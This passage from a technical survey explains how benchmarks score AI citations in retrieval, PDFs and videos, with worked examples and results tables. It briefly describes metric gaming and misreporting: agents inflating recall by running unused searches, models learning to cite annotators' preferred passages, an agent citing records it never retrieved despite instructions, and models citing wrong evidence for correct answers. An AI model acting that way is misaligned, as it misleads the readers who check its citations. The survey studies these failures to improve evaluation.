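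Character precision is very low in most search experiments. When Pipitone and Houir Alami retrieved the 64 best-matching chunks of text for each question, recall was 62.2% and precision was 1.45%. Retrieving this much text keeps precision low even with perfect recall. In their simplest setup, each chunk had 500 characters, so 64 chunks came to 32,000 characters, and a search that found all 632 reference characters for the Cardlytics question would have a precision of 2%. *StrucChunk* (2026) gives a smaller example, in which a 150-character reference clause inside a 500-character chunk gives full recall and a precision of 0.30. It concludes that recall is the better main measure for legal search. That is reasonable for a search tool whose output goes to a model, but recall would be a poor guide for citations, since a person has to read whatever the agent cites.

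Precision still has a ceiling when whole passages are counted. If a system must return $k$ passages and only $|E|$ are in the reference evidence, precision can't exceed $|E|/k$. *AI-Voyager* (2026) calculates this limit for the reduced version of LegalBench-RAG. With 15 passages per question, the highest possible average precision is 11.2%, which implies fewer than two reference passages per question. Its system reached 11.1% precision and 99.1% recall, so its precision was low but almost the highest possible. An agent that chooses how many passages to cite doesn't have this ceiling, so low precision does count against it.

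Yeginbergen and colleagues measured how far scores fall between the document and the exact passage. Their system, FullCite, makes a model follow every claim with a document's identifier and a verbatim quotation from it. They tested it on ASQA (ambiguous factual questions), BioASQ (biomedical questions) and ExpertQA (questions from experts in 32 fields). These are the F1 scores when a prompt alone asked for the citations:

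| Dataset | Questions | Qwen3-8B: document | Qwen3-8B: span | Gemma-3-12B: document | Gemma-3-12B: span |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ASQA | 580 | 33.87 | 12.80 | 18.16 | 12.42 |
| BioASQ | 678 | 58.08 | 6.18 | 36.57 | 28.84 |
| ExpertQA | 1,519 | 56.42 | 5.56 | 42.15 | 16.01 |

The span score is lower than the document score in all six comparisons, by anywhere from under 6 points to over 50. The gap is partly due to misquotation, because the span score measures how closely the quotation's wording overlaps with the reference passage, and a model can lose points by misquoting the correct sentence. In another version of FullCite, a program replaced inexact quotations with the closest text in the cited document, and the model could retry if its citations were invalid. Qwen's span score on ASQA rose from 12.80 to 61.87. Its document score also rose, from 33.87 to 80.98, so the repaired quotations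 can't fully explain the improvement. Even with the repairs, the span score remained well below the document score on all three datasets.

Both models are small, and stronger ones may copy text more reliably. BioASQ came with reference spans marked by people, whereas for ASQA and ExpertQA, GPT-5.4-mini extracted the spans and the researchers reviewed them by hand. The researchers also dropped about 850 questions whose documents contained no explicit supporting statement, which should have made the remaining questions easier to cite evidence for.

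### Retrieved, opened or cited

A benchmark can compute recall over any of several sets of documents from an agent's run. The largest is everything the agent's searches returned. A smaller set is what the agent opened and read, and the smallest is usually what it cited in its answer.

Recall over retrieved documents is a poor measure of the citations a reader will get. Suppose two agents retrieve pages 12, 13, 47 and 90 for the road budget question. One cites 12 and 47, and the other cites 13 and 90. Both have a retrieved recall of 1, but the first has a cited recall of 1 and the second has a cited recall of 0. Retrieved recall also never falls when an agent searches more, so an agent can raise it by running more searches, even if it ignores the results.

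Chen and colleagues report both scores for the same agents. With the best search tool they tested, GPT-5 ran about 22 searches per question and received five results each time, for a total of up to 109 documents. It cited an average of 4.3 documents, with a precision of 83.4%. Recall was 79.0% for the retrieved documents and 62.3% for the cited ones, so retrieved recall alone would overstate how much of the evidence reaches the reader.

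Systems also differ in which documents count as retrieved. The search agent in *Rethinking Agentic Search with Pi-Serini* (2026) separates searching, browsing the results and reading a document, and it logs the documents it surfaced, opened and cited as separate sets. It stores up to 1,000 results per query but at first shows the model previews of only five. If the scorer counts every stored result as retrieved, recall includes documents the model never saw.

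Sun, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *JevGPT*, compared Pi-Serini with their own agent on the BrowseComp-Plus questions. They computed recall separately for documents retrieved, inspected, passed to the main model as original text, and cited. The two agents retrieved a similar share of the reference documents, so retrieved recall alone would have shown almost no difference between them, but JevGPT inspected more of these documents and passed more on to the main model. It answered 90.5% of the questions correctly, against 82.1% for Pi-Serini. The agents differ in other ways too, so this doesn't prove that inspection caused the better answers.

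Recording the evidence an agent obtained separately from the evidence it cited helps to locate a failure. *APTInvestBench* (2026) tests agents that investigate cyberattacks. For 20.0% of the attackers' actions, GPT-6-Astra never obtained supporting evidence that was available. For another 22.4%, it obtained sufficient evidence but did not cite it in its report. Cited recall counts both as misses, although better searching would help only with the evidence the agent never obtained.

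Citations can also point outside the retrieved set. *ABF-Bench* (2026), a benchmark on tracing blockchain transactions, instructed agents to cite only records they had retrieved. Claude Code cited unretrieved records in 29 of its 31 runs, and most of those records had appeared only as entries in a list. Its recall was 0.54 when citations of unretrieved records counted and 0.10 when they didn't. The higher figure fairly measures whether the cited records support the findings, while the lower one also reflects whether the agent had looked at them, which a forensic investigator has good reason to require.

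High retrieved recall doesn't ensure a correct answer either. *VELD-QA* (2026), a benchmark on visual evidence in long documents, gave models retrieved pages instead of the reference pages. The Gemini models lost a good deal of accuracy even when the retrieved pages included every reference page, often because they cited the correct page but took the wrong value from it. Low retrieved recall also doesn't mean the agent lacked evidence. *CORE* (2026) ran the BrowseComp-Plus questions on a web collection in which many documents state the same facts, and recall was much lower than answer accuracy for every system. If ten documents state the same fact, an agent needs only one of them, but retrieving just that one gives it a recall of 10% when all ten count as reference evidence.

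### Matching by meaning

Everything so far depends on identity, which means that a cited page counts only if it is the very page in the reference evidence. That breaks down when a system rewrites its sources, for example by condensing documents into short notes, because a note has no page number to compare. Wu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *AuthTrace*, let a model judge match evidence by content instead. Their benchmark has 2,099 questions on 860 works by five modern Chinese prose writers, and the reference evidence for each question is a list of quotations. With $\hat{E}$ for the evidence a system supplies, the scores are:

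$$R = \frac{|\text{matched}(E, \hat{E})|}{|E|}, \qquad P = \frac{|\text{supporting}(\hat{E}, E)|}{|\hat{E}|}$$

For recall, the judge decides for each reference quotation whether a passage in the supplied evidence covers its key facts. For precision, it decides for each supplied passage whether the passage directly supports at least one reference quotation or the claim attached to it, and a passage that is only on the same theme doesn't count.

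On the Alder permit question, this method would give the five-year table credit, unlike page matching. The table covers both reference figures, so recall is 2/2, and it is the only passage supplied, so precision is 1/1. Because recall's numerator counts reference items and precision's counts supplied passages, there is no longer a single overlap to put into the set formula for F1, and a scorer has to compute F1 from precision and recall.

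The method still depends on which facts the annotators chose. The sentence "Alder issued 650 permits in 2018 and 2019 combined" would fully support the answer, but it contains neither yearly figure, so a strict judge would give it a recall of 0.

*RL-Guided Temporal Localization for Dual-Channel Retrieval in Long-Horizon Agent Memory* (Sheng, Wu and colleagues, 2026) uses the recall half of this method as a training signal. A judge checks whether the retrieved memories cover each reference item, and the share covered becomes part of the reward. The number of retrieved memories is fixed, so the system can't increase recall by retrieving more, which is the usual risk of rewarding recall alone.

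In AuthTrace's main experiment, recall correlated strongly with answer quality (0.96), while precision had a weak negative correlation (−0.39). HippoRAG2, which retrieves whole documents, had a recall of 88.3% and a precision of 2.1%, and it gave the best answers of the systems that had to find their own evidence. Mem0, which keeps condensed notes, had the highest precision, 20.2%, but a recall of only 65.4% and the worst answers. These scores measure the material each system gave to the answering model, not what the model cited. A model may be able to work with a precision of about 2%, but that would be too low for citations that a person has to check.

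The judge's errors also matter more when scores are low. It agreed with people on 91.2% of the recall decisions and 88.4% of the precision decisions that Wu and colleagues checked. If it wrongly accepted one in a hundred unrelated passages, those errors would account for nearly half of HippoRAG2's 2.1% score.

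## Locating the evidence on a page

An agent can point to evidence in a PDF by naming the document, the page, or a region of the page, usually a rectangle around a paragraph, table or figure. More exact pointers are harder for the agent to get right.

### Documents and pages

*Strategic Navigation or Stochastic Search?* scores agents on MADQA with evidence F1, computed once over pages and once over documents. Page F1 treats each page number in a particular document as a unit. Doc F1 drops the page numbers and removes duplicates, so five cited pages from one report count as a single document. An agent that cites nothing gets 0 on both, and the final scores are averages over all questions.

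In the Alder permit question, the reference evidence is page 12 of the 2018 report and page 9 of the 2019 report.

| Cited pages | Doc F1 | Page F1 |
|---|---|---|
| 2018 p. 12, 2019 p. 9 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 2018 p. 12, 2019 p. 4 (the school hall) | 1.00 | 0.50 |
| 2018 pp. 12–13, 2019 pp. 9–10 | 1.00 | 0.67 |
| 2018 p. 12 only | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| County report p. 3 | 0 | 0 |

The paper uses the difference between the two scores to diagnose "last-mile" failures, where an agent finds the right file but not the right page. The agent that cited the school hall page failed this way. But an agent that cites the right pages along with their neighbours also has a higher Doc F1 than Page F1. Page recall would distinguish the two agents, since it is 0.50 for the one that cited the school hall page and 1.00 for the one that cited neighbours.

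These are some of the results on MADQA's 500 test questions:

| System | Accuracy | Page F1 | Doc F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| People with keyword search | 82.2 | 79.3 | 93.4 |
| Gemini 3 Pro with keyword search | 82.2 | 78.5 | 90.2 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 with keyword search | 80.6 | 79.1 | 93.0 |
| GPT-5 with keyword search | 77.7 | 74.2 | 86.5 |
| Gemini 3 Pro with Google's File Search | 78.6 | 70.1 | 94.2 |
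| Claude Agent with Semtools | 72.6 | 51.1 | 89.5 |
| GPT-5 with OpenAI's File Search | 49.6 | 29.3 | 66.6 |

People and Gemini 3 Pro used the same search engine and reached the same accuracy. Their Page F1 differs by less than a point, well within the sampling error for 500 questions. But people solved 54 questions that Gemini missed, and Gemini solved 53 that people missed.

The Page F1 of Claude Agent with Semtools is 38 points below its Doc F1, while the difference for Claude Sonnet 4.5 with keyword search is 14 points. The tools probably explain part of this. Keyword search returned images of individual pages, each identified by file and page number. Semtools is a set of command-line programs that convert PDFs to text and search the result, so an agent may find the right sentence without a reliable way to tell which page it came from. In another setup, where models worked through the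 text with code, the researchers inserted page markers so that the models could cite pages accurately, but they don't mention doing this for Semtools.

OpenAI's File Search may also not have given the model page numbers, since the researchers asked for them only where the model could identify them from context. But GPT-5 did much worse with File Search on all three measures, so missing page numbers can't be the whole explanation. A low Page F1 is bad for the reader whatever the cause, but if the tool doesn't provide page numbers, a better model may not improve the score much.

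Agents had more trouble finding two pages in one document than finding one page in each of two documents. Across five models, accuracy was 61.2% on questions with both pages in the same document and 75.7% on questions that spanned documents. The number of pages between the two pieces of evidence hardly mattered, but their similarity in content did. Accuracy on same-document questions was 72.4% when the two pages were most similar and 34.8% when they were least similar. The paper suggests that questions across documents are easier because they often ask for an explicit comparison, so the agent knows what to look for.

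### Sorting the wrong answers

The paper's breakdown of agents' errors, mentioned earlier, comes from the same two F1 scores. The table gives the rule for each type of error, with its share of the wrong answers from 17 agents and of the 86 wrong answers from people. (The figure for people's refusals follows by subtraction.)

| Error | Rule | Agents | People |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong document | Doc F1 is 0 | 35.7% | 13% |
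| Right document, wrong page | Doc F1 is above 0, Page F1 is 0 | 23.0% | 27% |
| Right page, misread | Page F1 is above 0 | 28.8% | 55% |
| Refusal | No answer | 12.6% | 6% |

The rules use cited pages, so an agent that read the right document but cited another one counts as having the wrong document. They also count an agent as having found the evidence if it cites one correct page, even when the question needs several. An agent that finds the 2018 permit figure, never finds the 2019 one, and answers 310 would count as having misread the page, although it read the page correctly and failed at searching. The share of errors attributed to misreading is therefore probably somewhat too high, at least for questions that need several pages.

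The agents' shares also reflect the weaker agents more than the stronger ones, because weaker agents make more errors. GPT-4.1 Nano refused to answer 48.2% of the questions, and its refusals (about 241) were more than half of the total for all 17 agents. The best agents give more wrong answers because they misread the page than because they fail to find the document. Claude Sonnet 4.5, for example, misread the right page on 8.6% of questions and cited the wrong document on 4.0%.

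### Is 79 the ceiling?

It would be natural to treat people's Page F1 of 79.3 as the most an agent could hope for. But that average includes questions on which people never found the evidence. They refused or cited no correct page on 39 of the 500 questions, which costs 7.8 points if we count the refusals as zeros. On another 47 they cited at least one correct page but gave a wrong answer. The other 414 answers were correct. If $x$ is the average Page F1 on the correct answers and $y$ is the average on those 47, then:

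$$414x + 47y = 500 \times 0.793 \approx 396.5$$

Since $y$ must lie between 0 and 1, $x$ must lie between 0.84 and 0.96. Someone who always found the answer and cited pages as these people did would therefore score between 84 and 96, so agents have room to improve beyond 79.

People lost the remaining 4 to 16 points on answers that were correct. They may have cited unnecessary pages or left out necessary ones. They may also have cited good pages that the annotators didn't mark, because the annotators marked repeated evidence only once. The published scores don't show how much each cause contributed. A reviewer could find out by taking the correct answers with a Page F1 below 1 and checking whether the cited pages support them.

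That check would become more important as agents' scores approach the maximum. MADQA includes about 1,550 training questions with marked evidence, and an agent trained on them could learn to cite the earliest occurrence of a fact, which is the one annotators tended to mark. Its Page F1 would rise even though its citations were no more useful to a reader.

All the models in these tests date from 2025 or earlier, so the table may not show the current state of the art. Borchmann, Van Landeghem and colleagues (2026), who built MADQA, point to a public leaderboard in their conference slides.

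### Comparing boxes

Two boxes around the same evidence rarely coincide exactly, so scorers usually compare them by intersection over union (IoU), the measure ViDoRe V3 used for its annotators' zones:

$$\text{IoU}(A, B) = \frac{\text{area}(A \cap B)}{\text{area}(A \cup B)}$$

Suppose page 12 is scaled to 1,000 units in each direction, and its permit table spans 100 to 900 across and 200 to 400 down. The table's area is 800 × 200 = 160,000. An agent draws a box of the same size but 50 units too low. The two boxes share 800 × 150 = 120,000 units and together cover 200,000, so their intersection over union (IoU) is 0.60.

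| Agent's box | Shared area | Area covered together | IoU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right size, 50 units too low | 120,000 | 200,000 | 0.60 |
| Right size, 100 units too low | 80,000 | 240,000 | 0.33 |
| The 2018 row only, 20 units tall | 16,000 | 160,000 | 0.10 |
| The whole page | 160,000 | 1,000,000 | 0.16 |

A common rule counts a box as correct if its IoU is at least 0.5. Only the box that is 50 units too low passes. The box around the single row fails, although it contains the figure the reader wants.

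The rule is also much stricter for small elements. If a box has the right size but is too low by a fraction $s$ of its height, its IoU is $(1-s)/(1+s)$, which is at least 0.5 only when $s$ is at most one third. The permit table is 200 units tall, so a box can be 66 units too low and still pass. For a one-line note 20 units tall, the limit is under 7 units, or about 2 millimetres on an A4 page.

### CiteVQA's scores

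In CiteVQA, Ma and colleagues ask models to answer questions about PDFs and draw a box around each piece of evidence. The prompt tells models to box complete elements, such as a whole table or paragraph, so a model that boxes one row is breaking an explicit instruction. Recall is the share of crucial elements, those the answer could not do without in the masking test, that some predicted box matches:

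$$\text{Rec} = \frac{1}{|B_{\text{crucial}}|} \sum_{b \in B_{\text{crucial}}} \mathbf{1}\left[\max_{\hat b \in B_{\text{pred}}} \text{IoU}(\hat b, b) \ge 0.5\right]$$

A judge also looks at the image inside each predicted box and grades from 0 to 5 how well the evidence supports the answer. Ma and colleagues call this grade relevance. The judge separately grades the answer against the reference answer, again from 0 to 5. Strict Attributed Accuracy (SAA) is a pass or fail for each question. It adds a pass mark for the answer to the rule for citations given earlier:

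$$\text{SAA} = 1 \iff \text{Ans} \ge 4 \ \text{ and } \ (\text{Rel} \ge 4 \ \text{ or } \ \text{Rec} \ge 0.6)$$

To meet the recall threshold on a question with one or two crucial elements, a model has to match all of them, because matching one of two gives a recall of only 0.5. If the question has three, the model can miss one.

The relevance threshold is less clear-cut. The judge's instructions reserve 5 for flawless evidence and describe 4 as core evidence with minor flaws. They also tell the judge to give most good answers a 3 or 4, and to choose the lower grade when in doubt. The pass mark therefore falls within the range meant for most good citations, so a slightly stricter or more lenient judge could change many results.

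These are some of the results. Page recall is the share of pages with crucial evidence that the model cited. The answer and relevance grades are averages rescaled to 100.

| Model | Answer | Page recall | Recall | Relevance | SAA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini-3.1-Pro-Preview | 86.1 | 87.9 | 66.0 | 83.6 | 76.0 |
| Gemini-3-Flash-Preview | 84.5 | 91.8 | 45.4 | 75.7 | 65.4 |
| GPT-5.4 | 87.1 | 83.4 | 31.0 | 67.5 | 59.0 |
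| Qwen3-VL-235B-A22B | 72.3 | 57.8 | 11.3 | 35.3 | 22.5 |
| Qwen3.6-Plus | 85.9 | 49.9 | 7.7 | 25.0 | 17.5 |

Gemini-3.1-Pro-Preview has the highest SAA of the 20 models, at 76.0, and Qwen3-VL-235B-A22B has the highest among the open-weight models. Newer models have come out since, so current systems may score higher.

### How big is the gap?

GPT-5.4 has an answer score of 87.1 and an SAA of 59.0. The answer score is an average grade, while SAA is the share of questions that passed, so the 28-point difference is not the share of questions that the model answered correctly with wrong evidence.

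If grades are whole numbers, the two numbers still imply that GPT-5.4 failed on evidence alone in somewhere between 9% and 41% of questions. An answer score of 87.1 is an average grade of 4.355 out of 5. If every answer got a 4 or a 5, then all of them passed the answer test, and 41% of questions failed on evidence alone. If instead every passing answer got a 5 and every failing answer got a 3, the share of passing answers $p$ would satisfy $5p + 3(1-p) = 4.355$. That gives a share of about 68%, so only 9% of questions failed on evidence alone.

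The same calculation is more informative for some models. Qwen3.6-Plus has almost the same answer score as GPT-5.4, so at least 65% of its answers must have passed, but its SAA is only 17.5. It must therefore have given a passing answer with failing evidence on at least 47% of questions. Ma and colleagues call this pattern "attribution hallucination", and the averages alone show that it is common for this model.

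SAA also doesn't show how a model earned its credit. GPT-5.4 matched only 31.0% of crucial elements on average, so by the calculation used earlier for Kimi-K2.5, at least 7 of its 59 points came from the judge's relevance grade alone. The real number is probably much higher, because with about 1.6 crucial elements per question, recall is often all or nothing. If it always were, GPT-5.4 would have reached the threshold on 31% of questions, and 28 of its 59 points would have come from the relevance grade alone. The same estimate for Gemini-3.1-Pro-Preview is only 10 of 76 points.

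GPT-5.4 may well deserve that credit, since it usually cited the right page, but its score depends more than Gemini's on the judge being right. The judge was Qwen3-VL-235B-A22B, which was also the best open model tested, so it graded its own answers too.

### Wrong evidence or badly drawn boxes?

A low SAA could mean that models choose the wrong evidence, or that they choose the right evidence and draw the box badly. To find out, Ma and colleagues sorted the failed questions into four groups:

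| Failure | Share of a model's failures |
|---|---|
| The answer's grade was below 4 | the rest, roughly half |
| The answer passed, but the citation was on the wrong page or missing | 35% to 52%, together with wrong elements |
| The answer passed and the page was right, but the box was on the wrong element | counted with wrong pages |
| The answer passed and the box touched a crucial element, but imprecisely | 1% to 5% |

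This is better evidence of a gap than the difference between the two headline scores, because it counts individual questions with passing answers. If these ranges hold for GPT-5.4 and Gemini-3.1-Pro-Preview, GPT-5.4 gave a passing answer but cited the wrong page or element on 14% to 21% of all questions, and Gemini-3.1-Pro-Preview did so on 8% to 12%. The ranges can't hold for every model, because evidence problems account for at least 57% of Qwen3.6-Plus's failures, slightly more than the ranges allow. The breakdown therefore probably leaves out some of the 20 models.

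In one of GPT-5.4's failures, a user asks for the hourly rates under a contract if the client takes up every optional extension. GPT-5.4 correctly answers that the technical lead's rate is $170 an hour in the first extra year, but it draws its box around a different price table, where the rate is $145. A reader who checked the citation would think the correct answer was wrong.

The small share of imprecise boxes may understate how often models draw boxes badly, because the breakdown excludes questions where a badly drawn box passes on the judge's grade. Recall doesn't depend on that grade. Gemini-2.5-Pro had a page recall of 90.3 but a box recall of only 27.4, and poor drawing could account for much of that difference.

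Some drawing errors probably also count as wrong elements. The sorting uses IoU and a more lenient measure, the shared area divided by the area of the smaller box:

$$\text{MinCov}(A, B) = \frac{\text{area}(A \cap B)}{\min(\text{area}(A), \text{area}(B))}$$

A box on the right page counts as on the wrong element if its best IoU is below 0.3 and its best MinCov is below 0.5. A box around one row of the permit table has a MinCov of 1, so it counts as imprecise, which seems fair. But a box of the right size that is too low by 60% of its height has an IoU of 0.25 and a MinCov of 0.4, so it counts as on the wrong element, even though for the one-line note the error would be less than 4 millimetres.

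In another example from the paper, Qwen3-VL-235B-A22B answers correctly, but its boxes contain blank space or only part of the evidence. The model is unlikely to have taken its answer from blank space, so it more likely read the right element and gave the wrong coordinates. The sorting rules can't distinguish that error from choosing the wrong element. Page errors are similarly ambiguous. Models had to count pages from the start of the file and ignore the printed page numbers, so a model that copied the printed number could cite the wrong page after reading the right one.

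The quality of the page images also affects the scores. Ma and colleagues tested Qwen3-VL-235B-A22B with smaller images:

| Pixels per page | Answer | Recall | SAA |
|---|---|---|---|
| About 1 million (the standard setting) | 72.3 | 11.3 | 22.5 |
| Half as many | 66.8 | 4.2 | 11.8 |
| A quarter as many | 53.5 | 1.6 | 5.3 |

Halving the pixels reduced the answer score by less than a tenth but SAA by almost half. In the main comparison, GPT-5.4 received full-resolution pages and the Gemini models received the PDFs directly, while the open models received reduced images because of their limited context windows. Ma and colleagues acknowledge that these different inputs may explain part of the difference between closed and open models.

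### How a region supports an answer

A box tells the reader where to look but not what to do there. If someone asks how many permits Alder issued in 2018, the reader only has to find 310 in the table. If the question is about both years together, the reader has to find two figures and add them. Wei, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *VisProve*, ask models to label each region with the way it supports the answer:

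- **Quotation**: the reader can find the information directly in the region.
- **Compression**: the answer condenses what the region explicitly states.
- **Inference**: the answer requires a comparison, calculation or other reasoning.

The ReViE dataset has 3,941 questions about scientific papers and 8,523 marked regions, each with its page, section title, box and label. About 77% of the regions are labeled as quotations, 20% as inferences and 3% as compressions. GPT-5.6 Sol assigned the labels, with human review.

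To score a model's regions, Wei and colleagues pair them one-to-one with the reference regions so that the total IoU is as high as possible. With $P$ predicted regions and $G$ reference regions:

$$\text{Region-F1} = \frac{2 \sum_{\text{pairs}} \text{IoU}}{P + G}$$

Region-F1 has no IoU threshold, so a box with an IoU of 0.3 earns some credit. Typed-F1 uses the same formula but counts a pair only if the page, section and label all agree. Suppose a model boxes both Alder permit tables, with IoUs of 0.6 and 0.8, and gets the pages and sections right. It correctly labels the first as an inference but wrongly labels the second as a quotation. Its Region-F1 is 2 × 1.4 / 4 = 0.70, but its Typed-F1 is 2 × 0.6 / 4 = 0.30.

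VisProve is also the name of their model, a version of Qwen3-VL-8B trained on ReViE. As it writes, an added component estimates which region is relevant and reads the image there, and another estimates the label. Both estimates then influence the next word. These are its scores on the 409 test questions, next to the same base model with ordinary fine-tuning:

| | Page-F1 | Section-F1 | Region-F1 | Typed-F1 |
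|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 75.00 | 45.99 | 5.91 | 3.52 |
| VisProve | 75.73 | 53.24 | 9.68 | 5.48 |

The added components barely changed how well the model found pages, but they helped it find sections and regions. Typed-F1 covers all the questions, while Region-F1 covers only those on which a model cited exactly the right pages, so the two models' Region-F1 averages may come from different questions.

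The model's Typed-F1 of 5.48 is low mainly because of its boxes, rather than its labels for quotations and inferences. On the questions with exactly the right pages, VisProve's overlap score is only 9.68 before labels count, and requiring the correct label lowers it to 9.22. Labels are fairly easy to guess when most are quotations.

ReViE's boxes are hard to match because the evidence for 71% of its questions consists of individual sentences, which make thin boxes. VisProve also worked from small images. The median document has 14 pages, and at that length each page got at most 131,072 pixels, half as many as in the smallest setting that Ma and colleagues tested. The results are therefore weak evidence of what a larger model could do with legible pages. Wei and colleagues didn't test any frontier models. The commercial models they tested were all small, and the highest Typed-F1 among them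 was 3.21, from Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite without training on ReViE.

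## Locating the evidence in a video

A citation to a video points to a stretch of time, so the scorer compares two intervals instead of two boxes. Most published results on this task come from models that are given the right video along with the question. An agent has to find the video first, which is harder, and only a few benchmarks test that.

### Three ways to score an interval

Suppose the town council of Alder posts a recording of a meeting, and the clerk explains a delay between 40 and 60 seconds. Write $g$ for that reference interval and $p$ for the interval a model cites. The usual measures are:

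$$\text{IoU} = \frac{|p \cap g|}{|p \cup g|}, \qquad \text{IoP} = \frac{|p \cap g|}{|p|}, \qquad \text{Coverage} = \frac{|p \cap g|}{|g|}$$

IoU works as it does for boxes, with seconds in place of area. Intersection over prediction (IoP) is precision and coverage is recall, both counted in seconds.

| Cited interval | Shared time | IoU | IoP | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40–50 s | 10 s | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.50 |
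| 0–100 s | 20 s | 0.20 | 0.20 | 1.00 |
| 49–50 s | 1 s | 0.05 | 1.00 | 0.05 |
| 30–70 s | 20 s | 0.50 | 0.50 | 1.00 |

IoP rewards very short intervals, since a single second inside the reference scores as well as ten. Coverage rewards very long ones, so a model could get full marks by always citing the whole video. IoU is low at both extremes, but it gives 40–50 and 30–70 the same score. Which of these is better for a reader depends on the evidence. Any second will do if the clerk holds up a sign with the reason on it, but if the explanation takes the full 20 seconds, the shorter citation cuts it off halfway.

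### NExT-GQA, the earlier form

*Can I Trust Your Answer?* (Xiao, Yao and colleagues, 2024) introduced NExT-GQA. Its first results are now out of date, but later work still uses its scoring. The multiple-choice questions, which ask about causes and the order of events, come from an existing set of short videos. Annotators marked when each video shows the evidence for the answer, producing 10,531 segments for 8,911 questions. Models are given the video, and the combined score, Acc@GQA, is the share of questions on which a model picks the right option and its interval has an IoP of at least 0.5. Xiao and colleagues chose IoP because any moment that shows the answer should count as evidence.

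Their best-known finding is that a model with 69% accuracy grounded only 16% of its correct answers, but the 16% seems to be a share of all questions. *What You Ask is What You Ground* (Seo, Han and colleagues, 2026) lists a combined score of 15.8% for a model with 69.1% accuracy, which works out to about 23% of the correct answers. People answered 93% of the questions correctly and grounded 82%.

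Even 23% is close to what guessing would give. The average segment fills about a fifth of its video, so a tiny interval placed at random would pass the IoP test about 20% of the time. This model's intervals passed on 22.1% of all questions, which works out to 23% when its answer was right and 20% when it was wrong. (The model didn't cite these intervals itself. Xiao and colleagues inferred them from its attention, the internal weights it places on each frame.)

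Seo and colleagues tested two methods that predict an interval, one from Xiao and colleagues' own paper and one published later. Both gave nearly the same interval for every question about a given video. The average IoU between intervals for different questions was 0.86 for one method and 0.89 for the other, compared with 0.21 for the reference intervals. Seo and colleagues' own method lowered this average to 0.28 and reached a combined score of 21.5.

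*Chain-of-Glimpse* (2026) has since reported 32.1 with a 7-billion-parameter model. The answer options also raise scores. In *TOGA* (2025), one model scored 24.6 when it chose an option and 21.4 when a judge graded its free-form answers.

### EG-VQA: when it happened and what happened

*EG-VQA* (Huang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) requires a description with each interval. A model that cites 30 to 34 seconds must also describe what happens then, and the scorer checks both the interval and the description. The models receive the video here too, and they answer in their own words.

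The benchmark has 11,838 questions on 2,067 videos, with 2,889 of the questions set aside for testing. The videos come from three older datasets that already had timed descriptions of events, which annotators corrected. GPT-4o wrote the questions, answers and reference evidence from those descriptions. Two other models checked every item, and people settled their disagreements. In a final audit of 1,000 questions, people corrected 24 and removed 44 as invalid. If the rest of the dataset is similar, around 4% of the unaudited questions are invalid.

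The evidence score, EG-F1, takes four steps:

1. For every pair of a predicted item and a reference item, compute the IoU of the intervals and the similarity of the descriptions. Similarity is the cosine between sentence embeddings, lists of numbers that represent each description's meaning.
2. Keep a pair only if its IoU is at least $\alpha$ and its similarity is at least $\beta$.
3. Match predicted items to reference items one-to-one, choosing the matching with the highest total of IoU × similarity. One long interval therefore can't count for several reference items.
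4. With $M$ matched pairs, precision is $M$ divided by the number of predicted items, recall is $M$ divided by the number of reference items, and EG-F1 is their harmonic mean.

Huang and colleagues use three pairs of thresholds $(\alpha, \beta)$, namely (0.3, 0.5), (0.3, 0.75) and (0.5, 0.75), and average the three scores for the headline figure.

One of their videos shows how to make a lemon battery. Suppose a question about it has two items of reference evidence, "Roll the lemons" at 30–34 seconds and "Put copper wire and paper clips" at 34–53 seconds. A model predicts two items, and suppose the similarities come out as follows:

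| Predicted item | Reference interval | IoU | Similarity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25–34 s, "A person rolls lemons on a table" | 30–34 s | 4/9 = 0.44 | 0.80 |
| 38–58 s, "Metal pieces go into the fruit" | 34–53 s | 15/24 = 0.63 | 0.60 |

At (0.3, 0.5), both pairs pass and EG-F1 is 1. At (0.3, 0.75), the second description is too far from the reference wording, so only one pair passes and EG-F1 is 0.5. At (0.5, 0.75), the first interval fails as well, so EG-F1 is 0. The headline score is the average of the three, 0.5, although most readers would accept the evidence.

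Short events, like small boxes, are also harder to match. Starting five seconds early lowers the IoU to 0.44 for the four-second event, but only to 0.79 for the 19-second event.

### The Grounded Answer Score

EG-F1 ignores the answer, so a model could earn its evidence credit on one set of questions and its answer credit on another. To prevent that, Huang and colleagues also multiply the two on each question:

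$$\text{GAS} = \frac{100}{N} \sum_{i=1}^{N} a_i \, s_i$$

Here $N$ is the number of questions, and $a_i$ is 1 for a fully correct answer, 0.5 for a partially correct one and 0 for a wrong one. The evidence score $s_i$ is a version of EG-F1 without thresholds, in which each matched pair counts for its IoU × similarity. In the lemon example, the pairs are worth 0.44 × 0.80 = 0.36 and 0.63 × 0.60 = 0.38, so $s_i$ is about 0.37. If the answer is fully correct, the question adds 0.37 to the sum.

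Perfect intervals score only 0.7 if their descriptions have a similarity of 0.7 to the reference, so GAS is not the share of questions with a grounded answer.

| | People | GPT-5.6 Luna | EG-Reasoner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strict accuracy (fully correct answers) | 56.7 | 32.1 | 26.9 |
| Relaxed accuracy (half credit for partial answers) | 71.0 | 46.0 | 42.7 |
| F1 on time alone, IoU ≥ 0.3 | 89.5 | 41.9 | 48.0 |
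| EG-F1 at (0.3, 0.5) | 84.6 | 25.6 | 28.8 |
| EG-F1 at (0.3, 0.75) | 47.7 | 4.1 | 5.0 |
| EG-F1 at (0.5, 0.75) | 36.7 | 2.0 | 3.1 |
| EG-F1, average | 56.3 | 10.6 | 12.3 |
| GAS | 33.8 | 6.8 | 7.1 |

GPT-5.6 Luna gave the most accurate answers of the general models. Huang and colleagues trained EG-Reasoner, a 7-billion-parameter model, on the benchmark's own training questions, so it could have learned how the reference descriptions are worded and where their intervals tend to begin and end.

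Dividing GAS by relaxed accuracy gives the average evidence score on answers that earned credit, which is 0.48 for people and 0.15 for GPT-5.6 Luna. Most of the GAS gap between them therefore comes from evidence scores rather than accuracy.

Training the base model with a reward for only the answer and its format improved its evidence only slightly. Relaxed accuracy rose from 28.0 to 36.2, but EG-F1 rose only from 3.3 to 4.2. Adding a reward for evidence brought EG-F1 to 12.3 and relaxed accuracy to 42.7.

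### Why people score only 56

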